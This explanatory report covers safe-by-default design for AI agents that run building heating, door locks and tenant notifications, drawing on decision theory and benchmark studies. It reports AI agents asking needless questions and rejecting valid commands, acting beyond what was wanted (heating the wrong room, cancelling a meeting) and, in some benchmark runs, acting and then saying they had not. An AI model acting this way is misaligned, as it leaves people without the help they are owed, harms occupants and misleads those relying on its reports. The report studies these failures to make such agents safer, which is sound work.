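# Safe-by-default design for AI agents that control buildings and send notifications

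## What do these agents control, and what does "safe by default" mean?

Safe-by-default design for AI agents in buildings means setting up the system so that an unclear request, a lost message or a broken part still leads to an acceptable outcome. An agent is a system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies now sell such agents for offices, airports, hotels and university campuses. An agent can change a heating setpoint (the controller's target temperature, such as 20 °C). If connected to the right systems, it can also unlock a door or text a tenant. It can misinterpret a request, repeat an action by mistake, or fail to act when it should.

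An agent that looks after a rented office building might be able to adjust the heating, unlock the front door and message the tenants. These three powers need quite different defaults.

### From a remark to a valve

A tenant on the second floor types "it's cold in here". The model receives the message along with a description of the building and a list of available tools. The message doesn't specify a temperature, room number or end time, so the model has to supply them. It then produces a tool call, a structured request for other software to read or change something. The first call reads the room temperature, say 19 °C. The next requests a setpoint of 22 °C.

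That request should first go through a gateway, which is ordinary software that checks each tool call before passing it on to the equipment or the messaging service. The gateway can check that the agent has authority over that part of the building and that 22 °C is within the permitted range. The request then goes to the building management system, the controllers and software that run a building's heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and access. This system stores the new setpoint. A local controller compares the setpoint with the measured temperature and drives an actuator, a device that produces a physical effect. Here, the actuator is a motor that opens a radiator valve. Hot water flows into the radiator, and the tenant feels warmer some time later.

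In *Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments*, a work-in-progress draft for an internet research group, Ericsson engineer Jimenez (2026) describes nearly the same path for the remark "it is too hot". The agent reads the temperature, picks a comfortable target from the model's general knowledge, writes it to the thermostat, and monitors the sensor until the reading is within half a degree of the target. Jimenez puts part of the gateway's job into the tool. After every write, the tool queries the device again and reports the old value, the requested value and the value now in force. Jimenez builds this query, called a read-back, into the tool because a language model may omit it.

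As the draft acknowledges, a read-back confirms that the device accepted the value, but not that the value was the right response to the person. The design provides names that limit a command to one room, yet even the draft's own worked example omits the room and sends the new value to "thermostat". So far the system has run against 24 simulated device servers, and tests on real low-power hardware are still to come.

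A tenant message follows the first half of the same path. The building manager types "tell the third floor the water's off at two". The model writes the text, picks the recipients, and puts both in the tool call. The gateway can compare the recipients with the tenancy list and look for an identical message sent a minute ago. Then the messaging service accepts the text and delivers it, with no building management system or actuator involved. The service's acceptance is a weak read-back, because it confirms that the message was sent but not that anyone read it or that "two" meant this afternoon.

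### Why this differs from producing text

A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a setpoint change takes effect even if nobody is watching. The room also takes time to warm up. If it is still cold after five minutes and the tenant asks again, an agent that checks only the room sensor can't tell whether its first command failed or hasn't taken effect yet. To address this, Jimenez has the tool report that the value has not yet settled, and has each device publish an "adjusting" status while it carries out an earlier command.

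Valve motors, relays and compressors also wear with every start. An agent that raises and lowers a setpoint all day shortens their lives, even if each value is reasonable and no single tool call looks wrong in the log.

The new setpoint probably also affects several tenants who did not complain, because they share a heating zone with the one who did. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) review research on language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). They describe HVAC operation as "time-dependent" and safety-relevant, and conclude that a plausible output is not good enough. That seems right, and it is a stricter standard than most chatbot evaluations use.

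Actions also differ in how easily the agent can reverse them. It can put the heating back to 19 °C with little harm done, but it cannot take back a text telling two hundred tenants to evacuate. A correction would arrive after some of them were already on the stairs. Unlocking the front door is only partly reversible, because the agent can lock it again within seconds but can do nothing about anyone who has already walked in.

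### Mistaken, repeated and missed actions

A mistaken action is one that nobody with authority wanted. For example, the office agent makes one if it misreads "let the courier know" as "let the courier in" and unlocks the front door. A repeated action is a wanted action that happens more times than anyone intended, such as the water notice going out three times. A missed action is a wanted action that happens too late or not at all.

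Safety engineers have worked with a similar list for years. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a method for finding hazards by studying the commands that controllers give, names four types of hazardous control action:

- a command needed for safety never comes;
- an unsafe command comes;
- a potentially safe command comes too early or too late;
- an action stops too soon or goes on too long.

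Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, adds commands that arrive out of order.

Thomas's list matches the three errors above only loosely. Thomas asks whether a command creates a hazard, but a mistaken action may be merely annoying, such as setting the temperature to 21 °C when everyone wanted 20 °C. Thomas has no separate entry for repetition, but this report includes one because a second copy of a text message is a new event for everyone who receives it. A heating boost that runs all weekend would fall under "too long" in Thomas's list, but it counts here as a missed action because the command to end it never came.

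Measures that prevent one kind of error tend to cause another. If the agent asks for confirmation before every unlock, it will let in fewer strangers but keep more couriers waiting outside. If it resends a command whenever it gets no reply, fewer commands will be lost but more will run twice. A filter that discards the second of two identical requests will eventually discard a legitimate request, such as when two couriers arrive within ten minutes of each other.

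For this reason a single accuracy figure is of little use on its own, though the figures in circulation do show the size of the problem. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026) for *Sometimes it's more expensive than having humans*, Honeywell's technology chief, Suresh Venkatarayalu, put the accuracy of frontier models at perhaps 85%, far below the 99.9999% that customers expect. These are round numbers from an executive and should not be taken as measurements of any particular task. But if they were the share of actions that are right, and the office agent took a hundred actions a day, it would get fifteen wrong every day at 85% and one wrong in about 27 years at 99.9999%. A gateway that held every doubtful call for a person to review would catch many of the fifteen errors, but it would also delay some of the eighty-five correct actions.

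### Two origins of the idea

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion, is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty mechanism for blocking access tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. The equivalent for an agent is a default to no action, meaning that it changes nothing unless the evidence that the action is wanted passes a set threshold.

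The other origin is mechanical and does not involve permissions. In a lift, springs press the brakes on and electricity holds them off, so a power cut stops the car. Many gas valves close when they lose their control signal. The designer works out which condition does the least harm when nobody is in control, and builds the equipment to go into it automatically. That condition is the fallback state, which the equipment enters when commands stop, conflict or become untrustworthy.

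The two traditions recommend the same thing much of the time. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, the security researcher Massacci explains why they sometimes differ. Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that people use a computer system to get information. Someone who is refused a file still has everything they had before, so the refusal is harmless. Refusal can cause harm when the software controls physical equipment. If it denies a person control of a heater or an aircraft, the heater stays off and the aircraft keeps descending. The software may classify that state as good, while the person regards it as out of control.

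Massacci's building example comes from Lappeenranta in Finland, where a flood of hostile internet traffic cut a heating system's controllers off from their remote server. The controllers rebooted to restore the connection, failed, and rebooted again, until the loop shut the heating down. By Massacci's account, the residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and put it behind a firewall. The problem was a badly chosen fallback state, since the controllers had not refused anybody permission. Massacci adds that things could have been worse if the controllers had also rejected manual access. The example also shows a default moving from one setting to another without anyone checking it, because rebooting on a lost connection is sensible for an office printer but not for a boiler in a Finnish winter.

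Another weakness in applying the 1975 rule to agents is the claim that people notice refusals quickly. They do when they are waiting at the keyboard. But if a pipe is close to freezing at three in the morning and the office agent, unsure of a sensor reading, leaves the heating alone, nobody is waiting for a response, so nobody notices the missed action until the pipe bursts.

Doing nothing is therefore not a safe default for everything the office agent does. Keeping the front door locked is right when a stranger arrives at midnight but wrong in a fire, which is why some doors must unlock when the power fails. Leaving the heating setting unchanged is fine if it was at 19 °C, but less so if somebody had turned it down to 8 °C for a holiday week that has just ended. An unsent newsletter does no harm, but people could be hurt if the agent doesn't tell them about a gas leak.

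Massacci notes that an official US catalogue of security measures for control systems includes an instruction to select an appropriate failure mode, open or closed, but no guidance on how to select it. Making that choice is most of the work of designing a safe default. In practice, safe by default means that someone decides in advance, for each action, what happens when the agent is unsure or stops responding, and that ordinary software, rather than the model, carries out the decision.

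### What is in use

The most careful survey of the research is the one by Neubauer and colleagues, published in September 2026. They sorted 66 peer-reviewed studies by, among other things, who is responsible for what happens to the equipment. Their scale has four levels:

1. The model gives advice, and a person decides and acts.
2. The model produces something such as code or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before it runs.
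3. The model issues commands directly, without prior approval, where little is at stake, as with comfort setpoints.
4. The model issues commands that bear on safety, such as emergency ventilation or a boiler shutdown, and no person approves them.

The office agent would be at level 3 when it changes the heating by a degree or two. The review covers heating and cooling, not doors, but by the same reasoning an agent that unlocks a door without being asked belongs at level 4. Jimenez makes the same distinction, letting an agent adjust thermostats by itself within safe bounds but requiring a person to confirm every action on a lock.

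Neubauer and colleagues found four studies at level 3 and none at level 4. Only four of the 66 studies reached a pilot in a real building, and two of those describe the same office, so there were three separate deployments. None reported sustained operation. In the office pilot, a model chose temperature settings from heat maps and occupants' feedback over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, with a reported energy saving of 47.9%. That figure doesn't show how often the model misread an occupant or sent a command twice.

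The review has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It covers only English-language, peer-reviewed work indexed by the end of March 2026, and one person did all the coding. It leaves out preprints and vendors' systems, where much of the current engineering happens, so it may also miss failed deployments. Commercial products have since gone further than anything it covers.

Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition on October 14, 2026. The platform puts AI agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but the autonomous mode is not yet open to customers. "We have not opened up an autonomy right now", Venkatarayalu said in an interview for *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026), adding that people would probably stay in the loop for the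 next two to three years. After that, customers will decide when to switch. Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), however, reported that customers can use any of the three modes, and that operators can override the platform at any time. Pilots are under way at a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University, two Honeywell campuses and Nvidia's headquarters, where the first job was separating real alarms from many false ones.

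Willow, which sells building-management software, says it has gone further. Its Control Agents act directly on equipment, and each customer sets how much autonomy the agents have, from recommending a change for approval to making it alone. According to Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026), the new agent features were live by the end of September across buildings belonging to Fortune 100 companies. The safeguards listed in the article include approval thresholds, human override, the ability to roll back changes and a complete audit trail. On its site, *Operational AI for the built world*, Willow also promises adjustments "within configured limits". Neither source reports how many customers let the agents act alone, or how often the agents have taken a wrong action, repeated one or missed one.

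## When should an agent act, ask or do nothing?

An agent that is unsure what somebody wants can act, ask or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the person is to want the action and how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) works out this trade-off for desktop software, such as a calendar, that offers help before anyone asks. The same algebra applies equally well to locks and radiators.

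### The threshold for acting

There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the agent either takes it or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user.

| | The person wants the action | The person does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | U1 | U2 |
| The agent does nothing | U3 | U4 |

Let p be the probability, given everything the agent can observe, that the person wants the action. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

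- acting: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- doing nothing: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

On a graph against p, these are two straight lines. They cross at a value called p*, and the agent should act above it and hold back below it. Only two differences determine where they cross. B = U1 − U3 is the benefit of acting when the person wants the action, and C = U4 − U2 is the cost of acting when they don't. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives pB = (1 − p)C, so

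p* = C / (B + C)

Suppose an unclear message might be a request to turn on a light. Say that a correct guess is worth 1 and a light nobody wanted costs 1. Then the agent should turn it on whenever p is above 0.5. If the message might be a request to unlock the front door, a correct guess may still be worth only 1, since someone could have gone down to let the courier in. But letting in a stranger might be 99 times as bad, which puts p* at 0.99. (These costs, like the others below, are invented for illustration, and only their ratios matter.)

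The threshold p* depends on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises p*, and that failing to take a wanted action is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. For the front door, C is presumably lower at noon, when a receptionist is in the lobby, than at midnight.

A designer can also pick a threshold directly, without specifying utilities. As Horvitz points out, this still assumes some set of utilities, and the formula gives their ratio: C/B = p*/(1 − p*). A building manager who lets the agent unlock at 90% confidence is implicitly treating letting in a stranger as only nine times as bad as letting in a courier is good. Many managers would probably choose a higher threshold if they saw that ratio.

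### When a question is worth asking

Horvitz then adds a third line to the graph, for asking the person. In a simplified version, a question costs q whether or not the person wants the action, and the answer is always prompt and correct. Compared with doing nothing, the three choices are worth:

- doing nothing: 0
- acting: pB − (1 − p)C
- asking: pB − q

An agent that asks gets the benefit whenever the person wants the action and never takes an unwanted action, but it loses q each time it asks. Asking beats doing nothing when p is above q/B and beats acting when p is below 1 − q/C, so it is the best choice between those limits. As q rises, the limits move towards each other, and they meet at p* when q reaches BC/(B + C). If q is higher than that, the agent should never ask.

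With q = 0.3, the two cases come out like this:

| | B | C | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above | Never ask if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Front door | 1 | 99 | 0.3 | 0.3 and about 0.997 | about 0.997 | 0.99 |

The lower limit is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on C. If someone is available to answer, a more dangerous action means the agent should ask more often, but not that it should do nothing more often. At p = 0.6, asking is worth 0.3 in both cases, while acting without asking is worth 0.2 for the light and −39 for the door.

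So whether an agent should "do nothing when unclear" depends on B and C. The rule is right for the door if nobody is available to ask and p is below 0.99, but wrong for the light at p = 0.6. If B is 99 times C, as it might be for turning on the heating when a pipe is about to freeze, the agent should act whenever p is above 0.01.

Written instructions for today's models tend to leave out these consequences. The smart-home prompt in *SMH-Bench* (2026), for example, instructs the assistant to act if a request has one reasonable interpretation and to ask otherwise, which applies the same rule to a light and a door. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, instructs the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent. This comes closer to accounting for the consequences, but leaves the model to decide how to weigh them.

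### Doing less, and what to make of silence

Horvitz built the analysis into LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want their calendar. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If LookOut did nothing when the user wanted help, they could click an icon to start it.

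One of Horvitz's design principles was that an agent should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting from the email, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

For a heating agent, doing less might mean raising the temperature by one degree for an hour instead of by three degrees until further notice. Suppose the full change has the same benefit and harm as in the light example, and the small one brings 0.6 of the benefit if the tenant wants it and 0.2 of the harm if not. With q still at 0.3, the agent should do nothing below p = 0.25, make the small change up to 0.5, ask up to 0.7, and make the full change above that. The small change replaces asking in half of the range where the agent would otherwise ask. Some actions, such as unlocking a door, have no smaller version, but an agent that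 is unsure about a message to a tenant can leave it as a draft for the manager to send.

If the user didn't answer, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability, and longer if the user said "hmmm". Then its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut treated silence as a no, which was harmless because the icon was still there.

Unanswered questions caused trouble in Electric Elves, an office system that Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each member of a research group had an agent that could reschedule meetings for them. At first, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the agent act alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. After one of these timeouts,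 an agent mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

Asking is worth less when an answer may not come. Suppose only half of all questions are answered in time, and the agent treats silence as no. Asking is then worth pB/2 − q. For the door, the range of p in which the agent should ask shrinks to between 0.6 and about 0.992. For the light, no such range remains, so the agent should act when p is above 0.5.

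Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. The agent asks, waits for a limited time, gains more time with a small step such as delaying a meeting, and makes the decision itself only if that is still the best option. In their model, the value of a decision is its expected quality minus a penalty for waiting, averaged over the times when an answer might arrive. For a courier at the door, the small step could be a message saying that someone will be down in two minutes.

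### Can the agent's probability be trusted?

All these thresholds assume that p is calibrated, meaning that people want the action in about nine out of ten requests to which the agent assigns 0.9. LookOut's estimate came from a classifier trained on labelled examples. A language model often just generates a number as text, and that number tends to be too high.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models judge whether agents built on the same models had completed 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 77% chance of success, but the actual success rate was 22%. GPT-5.2 Codex overestimated by 38 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 34. These results may not carry over to interpreting tenants' requests or to newer models. Still, overconfidence is the more dangerous error. If the office agent reported a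 probability of 0.998 for each of a batch of unlock requests but was right about only 90% of them, it would unlock the door every time, at an average value of −9 per request.

One remedy is to record an agent's stated confidence and whether it succeeded, then fit a curve that converts confidence into a probability of success. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues found that this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the correction can't help a model distinguish successes from failures. Given one of each, the model rated the success higher only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the correction, an agent like this would be well calibrated, but it would give nearly every request a similar, middling probability and so ask about the door every time.

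Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state more accurate confidences. The training scored each stated confidence c by 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average this score is highest when c equals the true probability of success, so exaggerating lowers it. In a simulated household, the average gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. An error of around 0.1 might be acceptable for the light, where the range for asking is 0.4 wide, but it is far too large for the door, where the agent has to distinguish 0.997 from 0.95.

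It would be hard to check that an agent gets fewer than 0.3% of door unlocks wrong. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 correct unlocks in a row, or most of a year at three a day. When a wrong action would do much more harm than a missed one, it seems better to ask, or to require separate evidence such as the courier's name on a delivery list, than to rely on the model's own confidence.

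A good estimate is also useless if the agent ignores it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, the same stakes as the light. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stakes. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost up to 100. At the highest penalty, the formula requires 99% confidence before answering, but the models still answered almost everything. Both findings fit a model that always goes ahead when its estimate is above one half, which would look rational at even stakes and reckless at 100 to 1.

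Wang and colleagues then took the decision away from the models and applied the threshold afterwards, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest set of questions, with high penalties, all ten models scored better but still below zero, the score they would have got by never answering. So a gateway that enforces the threshold helps, but it can't make up for an inflated p.

An agent's confidence may be low because the request is vague or because the job is difficult, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method in which the model reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately and must ask a question when uncertainty about the request passes a fixed limit. Separating them looks useful for buildings, but the fixed limit is less useful because an agent that controls both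 lights and locks needs a different limit for each.

### More than one possible goal

Horvitz's table covers one goal at a time. Suppose "it's cold in here" comes from an account that two tenants share. There is a 50% chance that it refers to room A, a 40% chance that it refers to room B, and a 10% chance that it is small talk. With B = C = 1, heating room A is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and heating room B is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Asking "which room?" is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

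*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. For each possible question, the agent simulates the answers, works out the best action after each one, and averages the results. It asks only if that average exceeds the expected result of acting now by more than the penalty for asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and shopping, this procedure equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of games, the best fixed confidence threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for asking rose, consistent with the formula 1 − q/C. But at the highest penalty in that set, the procedure still asked too much, scoring −0.96 where never asking would have scored 0.

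Sometimes the agent can act without asking even when the goal is unclear. If rooms A and B share a heating zone, warming the zone suits either tenant and is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which beats asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar test. The agent should act if some action is acceptable under every possible goal, and ask if each goal is achievable but no single action suits them all. If the constraints rule out every action, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. Needless interventions made up most of GPT-6 Astra's errors on the paper's benchmark. The test doesn't use probabilities, so if applied literally, it would make the agent ask here because of the 10% chance of small talk.

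### Other people, and the next request

Horvitz's utilities are for the user, but in a building B and C have to include everyone the action affects. If a tenant gains 1 from extra heat and four neighbours in the same zone each lose 0.3, the total is −0.2, so the agent should leave the heating alone even if it is certain what the tenant wants. Asking the tenant won't reveal the neighbours' losses.

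The formulas also evaluate each request in isolation. One Electric Elves agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Scerri and colleagues say that it was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but ignoring the nuisance to everyone else. Each delay seemed to do little harm, but one longer delay would have been much less disruptive than the series. The burden of repeated questions adds up in the same way. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The tenth question of the afternoon surely annoys a manager more than the first, and it may go unread.

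*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to choose whether an agent should ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. Including lookups is valuable because checking a delivery list, for example, takes little effort and disturbs nobody. The controller picks the option with the best predicted success, minus penalties for the burden of the interaction and for the risk of an unauthorised irreversible change. To train it, the researchers copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available option at each. But each trial measured only one intervention, after which the original agent carried on alone. The training data therefore couldn't show what happens when the controller steps in repeatedly, and results depended closely on how often it did. The controller now hands back control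 after choosing the same kind of step three times in a row.

Mistakes are also correlated. If the model misreads a message about a courier on Monday, it will probably misread a similar one on Tuesday. One wrong unlock should therefore lower p for every similar request that follows, and someone has to build that adjustment into the system.

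## Can current models recognise an unclear or impossible request?

Current models usually notice when a request names a device that doesn't exist. They are less reliable when a request leaves out a detail or contradicts itself, and some also ask a lot of needless questions. Researchers test three kinds of problem request:

- An impossible request asks for something the building can't do, such as turning on a fan in a room that has none. The agent should say so and change nothing.
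- An underspecified request leaves out something the agent needs. "Turn up the heating" is underspecified if it could mean any of several rooms. The agent should look up the missing detail or ask for it.
- An indirect request describes a problem instead of an action, as in "the dining room feels like a steamer". The agent should work out which device would help.

A request can be of more than one kind. "It's stuffy in here" is both indirect and impossible if the ventilation is already at full power.

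In most tests, researchers simulate a home or an office in software, give the agent requests with known correct responses, and compare its actions with those responses.

### Devices that do not exist

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *HomeBench*, built 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each and generated more than 170,000 instructions. An instruction is invalid if it names a device that the home doesn't have or a function that the device lacks. The model receives the state of every device and the commands each device accepts. It must reply with the right commands, or with the fixed text "error_input" if the instruction is invalid, and has no option to ask a question.

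| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with four examples | o3-mini with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, valid | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One device, invalid | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Several devices, all valid | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all invalid | 0.0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, some valid | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

These models are now old, and the 0.0% makes their performance look worse than it was. An instruction counted as a success only if the model got every part right, and the test set had just 97 instructions of that type. GPT-4o scored 55 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for individual parts. Four worked examples raised its success rate to 61.9%, which suggests that it had often detected the errors without examples but couldn't report several at once.

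GPT-4o also rejected valid commands, which accounted for about 28% of its failures. In one case, the user asked to set a bedroom light to 50% brightness, and the model replied "error_input", apparently because the light was off.

### Looking things up first

*SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, lets the agent ask questions. It has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. After each control task, the simulator checks that the right devices changed and that unrelated devices did not. An agent therefore fails if it turns on every light on the floor to be sure of getting the right one.

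The researchers ran each of 13 models in two settings. In direct reasoning (DR), the model receives a full description of the home and gives its whole answer at once. As an environment-interactive agent (EIA), it starts with little more than lists of rooms and devices. It then uses tools to look up details and send commands, and sees each result before choosing the next step.

The 150 ambiguous tasks include complaints ("the room is too dark") and requests that leave out a detail, such as how long to heat lunch in the oven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 61.3% of these tasks in the direct setting and 91.3% with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 72.7% to 92.0%, and 12 of the 13 models did better with tools.

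The direct setting already gives the model all the information about the home, so working in steps probably improves results by helping the model find the relevant facts and decide whether anything is still missing. Some of the gap may also come from the direct setting's stricter format, which requires the model to label its answer as a question or an action.

Larger homes made ambiguous requests harder for most models. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 98.7% in the smallest homes to 83.3% in the largest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 98.7% to 63.3%. Sonnet scored 93.3% in both. The largest size is a single home with only 30 ambiguous tasks, so these figures are rough, but an office building can easily have more than 135 devices.

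### Needless questions and wrong guesses

For four models in the direct setting, *SMH-Bench* counts needless questions, where the model asked when it should have acted, and wrong guesses, where it acted when it should have asked. A success rate alone doesn't show whether a model asks too much or too little.

| Model | Needless questions | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
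| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

These counts make guessing look rarer than it is, because most of the tasks are clear. If all the unclear requests were among the 150 ambiguous tasks, GPT-5.4 guessed on at least 17% of them and asked needlessly on about 6% of the rest. Given the consequences discussed in the previous section, Sonnet's pattern is more acceptable for lights than for locks.

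Similar differences appear outside the home. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents long tasks with some of the instructions missing and let them question a simulated user. Among trials in which the agent asked at least one question, an AI judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many in 38% of its trials and Gemini models asked too few in 31% of theirs. The most common fault overall was poor wording, especially packing several questions into one.

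Requiring agents to ask more clarifying questions helps only up to a point. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested agents that turn plain-English questions into database queries, and found that they often stopped asking for clarification while ambiguities remained. Making them ask more improved the results. But when they had to ask ten clarifying questions, an average of only 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, while 2.9 were unimportant and the user couldn't answer 1.8.

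Instructions alone may not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Li, Wu and Meng instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. The other depends on whether the request really was ambiguous. Another trained agent, in *CLEAT* (2026), asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

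### Complaints instead of commands

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, simulated how devices gradually change a room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality. Half of their 600 test episodes are impossible, because a device is missing, is already at its limit, or would have to meet contradictory times. GPT-5.1 had the best results overall:

| Request | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
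| Direct command | 86% | 92% |
| Indirect complaint | 80% | 50% |
| Action at a set time | 60% | 100% |
| Action when another device finishes | 72% | 92% |
| Several devices coordinated in time | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so a score of 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points. Even so, GPT-5.1 did much worse on impossible complaints than on impossible commands. A complaint leaves the agent free to try something else, and the substitute may be wrong. In one episode, the user wanted to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, and the older GPT-4.1 ran the living-room heat pump instead of telling the user. An agent making the same mistake in an office would heat the second floor because the third floor's heater is missing.

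When GPT-4.1 failed on a complaint that the devices could resolve, 71% of its errors were in operating the devices, such as using the wrong one or skipping a step, and only 11% were in working out what the person wanted. Allowing it to ask questions, and giving it feedback after failures, raised its success rate from 44% to at most 54%. Some of the failures were due to the scoring. GPT-4.1 often set lights to fade in over two or three seconds, but the simulator checked them immediately. Waiting three seconds before checking raised the score from 44% to 62%.

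GPT-5.1 got better results but was slower, taking an average of 109 seconds to deal with a possible complaint, compared with 24 for GPT-4.1. That delay may be tolerable for heating, which is slow anyway, but not for lighting when someone is standing in a dark corridor.

### Commands for later

Scheduled automation was the weakest category for most models in *SMH-Bench*. In these tasks, the model has to create a rule, such as turning on the hallway lights when a sensor detects movement, and get both the trigger and the action right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 70.7% in the direct setting, but its score fell to 64.0% with tools. GPT-5.4's score fell from 65.3% to 49.3%. In one failure, the model correctly interpreted a rule for stair and corridor lights and asked about some of the sensors, but never created the rule. The user might not discover this missed action until they used the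 stairs in the dark.

Seo and colleagues identify missing error feedback as one cause. When an immediate command contains a mistake, the device returns an error and the agent can correct it. More than 40% of the successful episodes with immediate commands involved such a correction. But the scheduling tool confirms only that it has stored a command, and the agent receives no error if the command fails later. Prompting the model to review its own schedule fixed at most 18.5% of failures on one type of task and none on another. When the system immediately reported that the scheduled commands had failed, the model recovered in 55–67% of cases.

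That last result assumes perfect detection of failures, so it is an upper limit. Still, it suggests that a read-back when a scheduled command runs would be much more useful than asking the model to check its work in advance.

### Knowing when to stop

Some problems appear only after the agent has started. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments, including email, banking and travel booking. The two tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting records. The agent scores only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks about the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

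Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks but correctly held back on only 59.1% of the others. They did best when they lacked a suitable tool, with an average pair score of 67%, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, at 28%. A heating agent would face conflicting evidence if two sensors in the same room disagreed.

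The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that called for an action and 61.8% of those that only called for information. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged partway through, the agent had already seen the problem and continued.

An agent that holds back also needs to say so. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent took no action but didn't clearly refuse or ask. In a building, this could leave a tenant waiting for heat that isn't coming. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then said it hadn't.

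GPT-5.4 asked too many questions in SMH-Bench, but here it was better at acting than at holding back, so its tendencies seem to depend on the task. Newer models are not reliably better. Liu and colleagues found that, across generations, Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models improved at acting but got worse at holding back. The newest models they tested already have successors.

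One simple remedy is to tell the agent to stop when it is unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 risky, underspecified scenarios, some involving smart locks and home controls. In one example, the user wants to give delivery access to an Alice Smith, but the agent can't be sure which person the user means. A language model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

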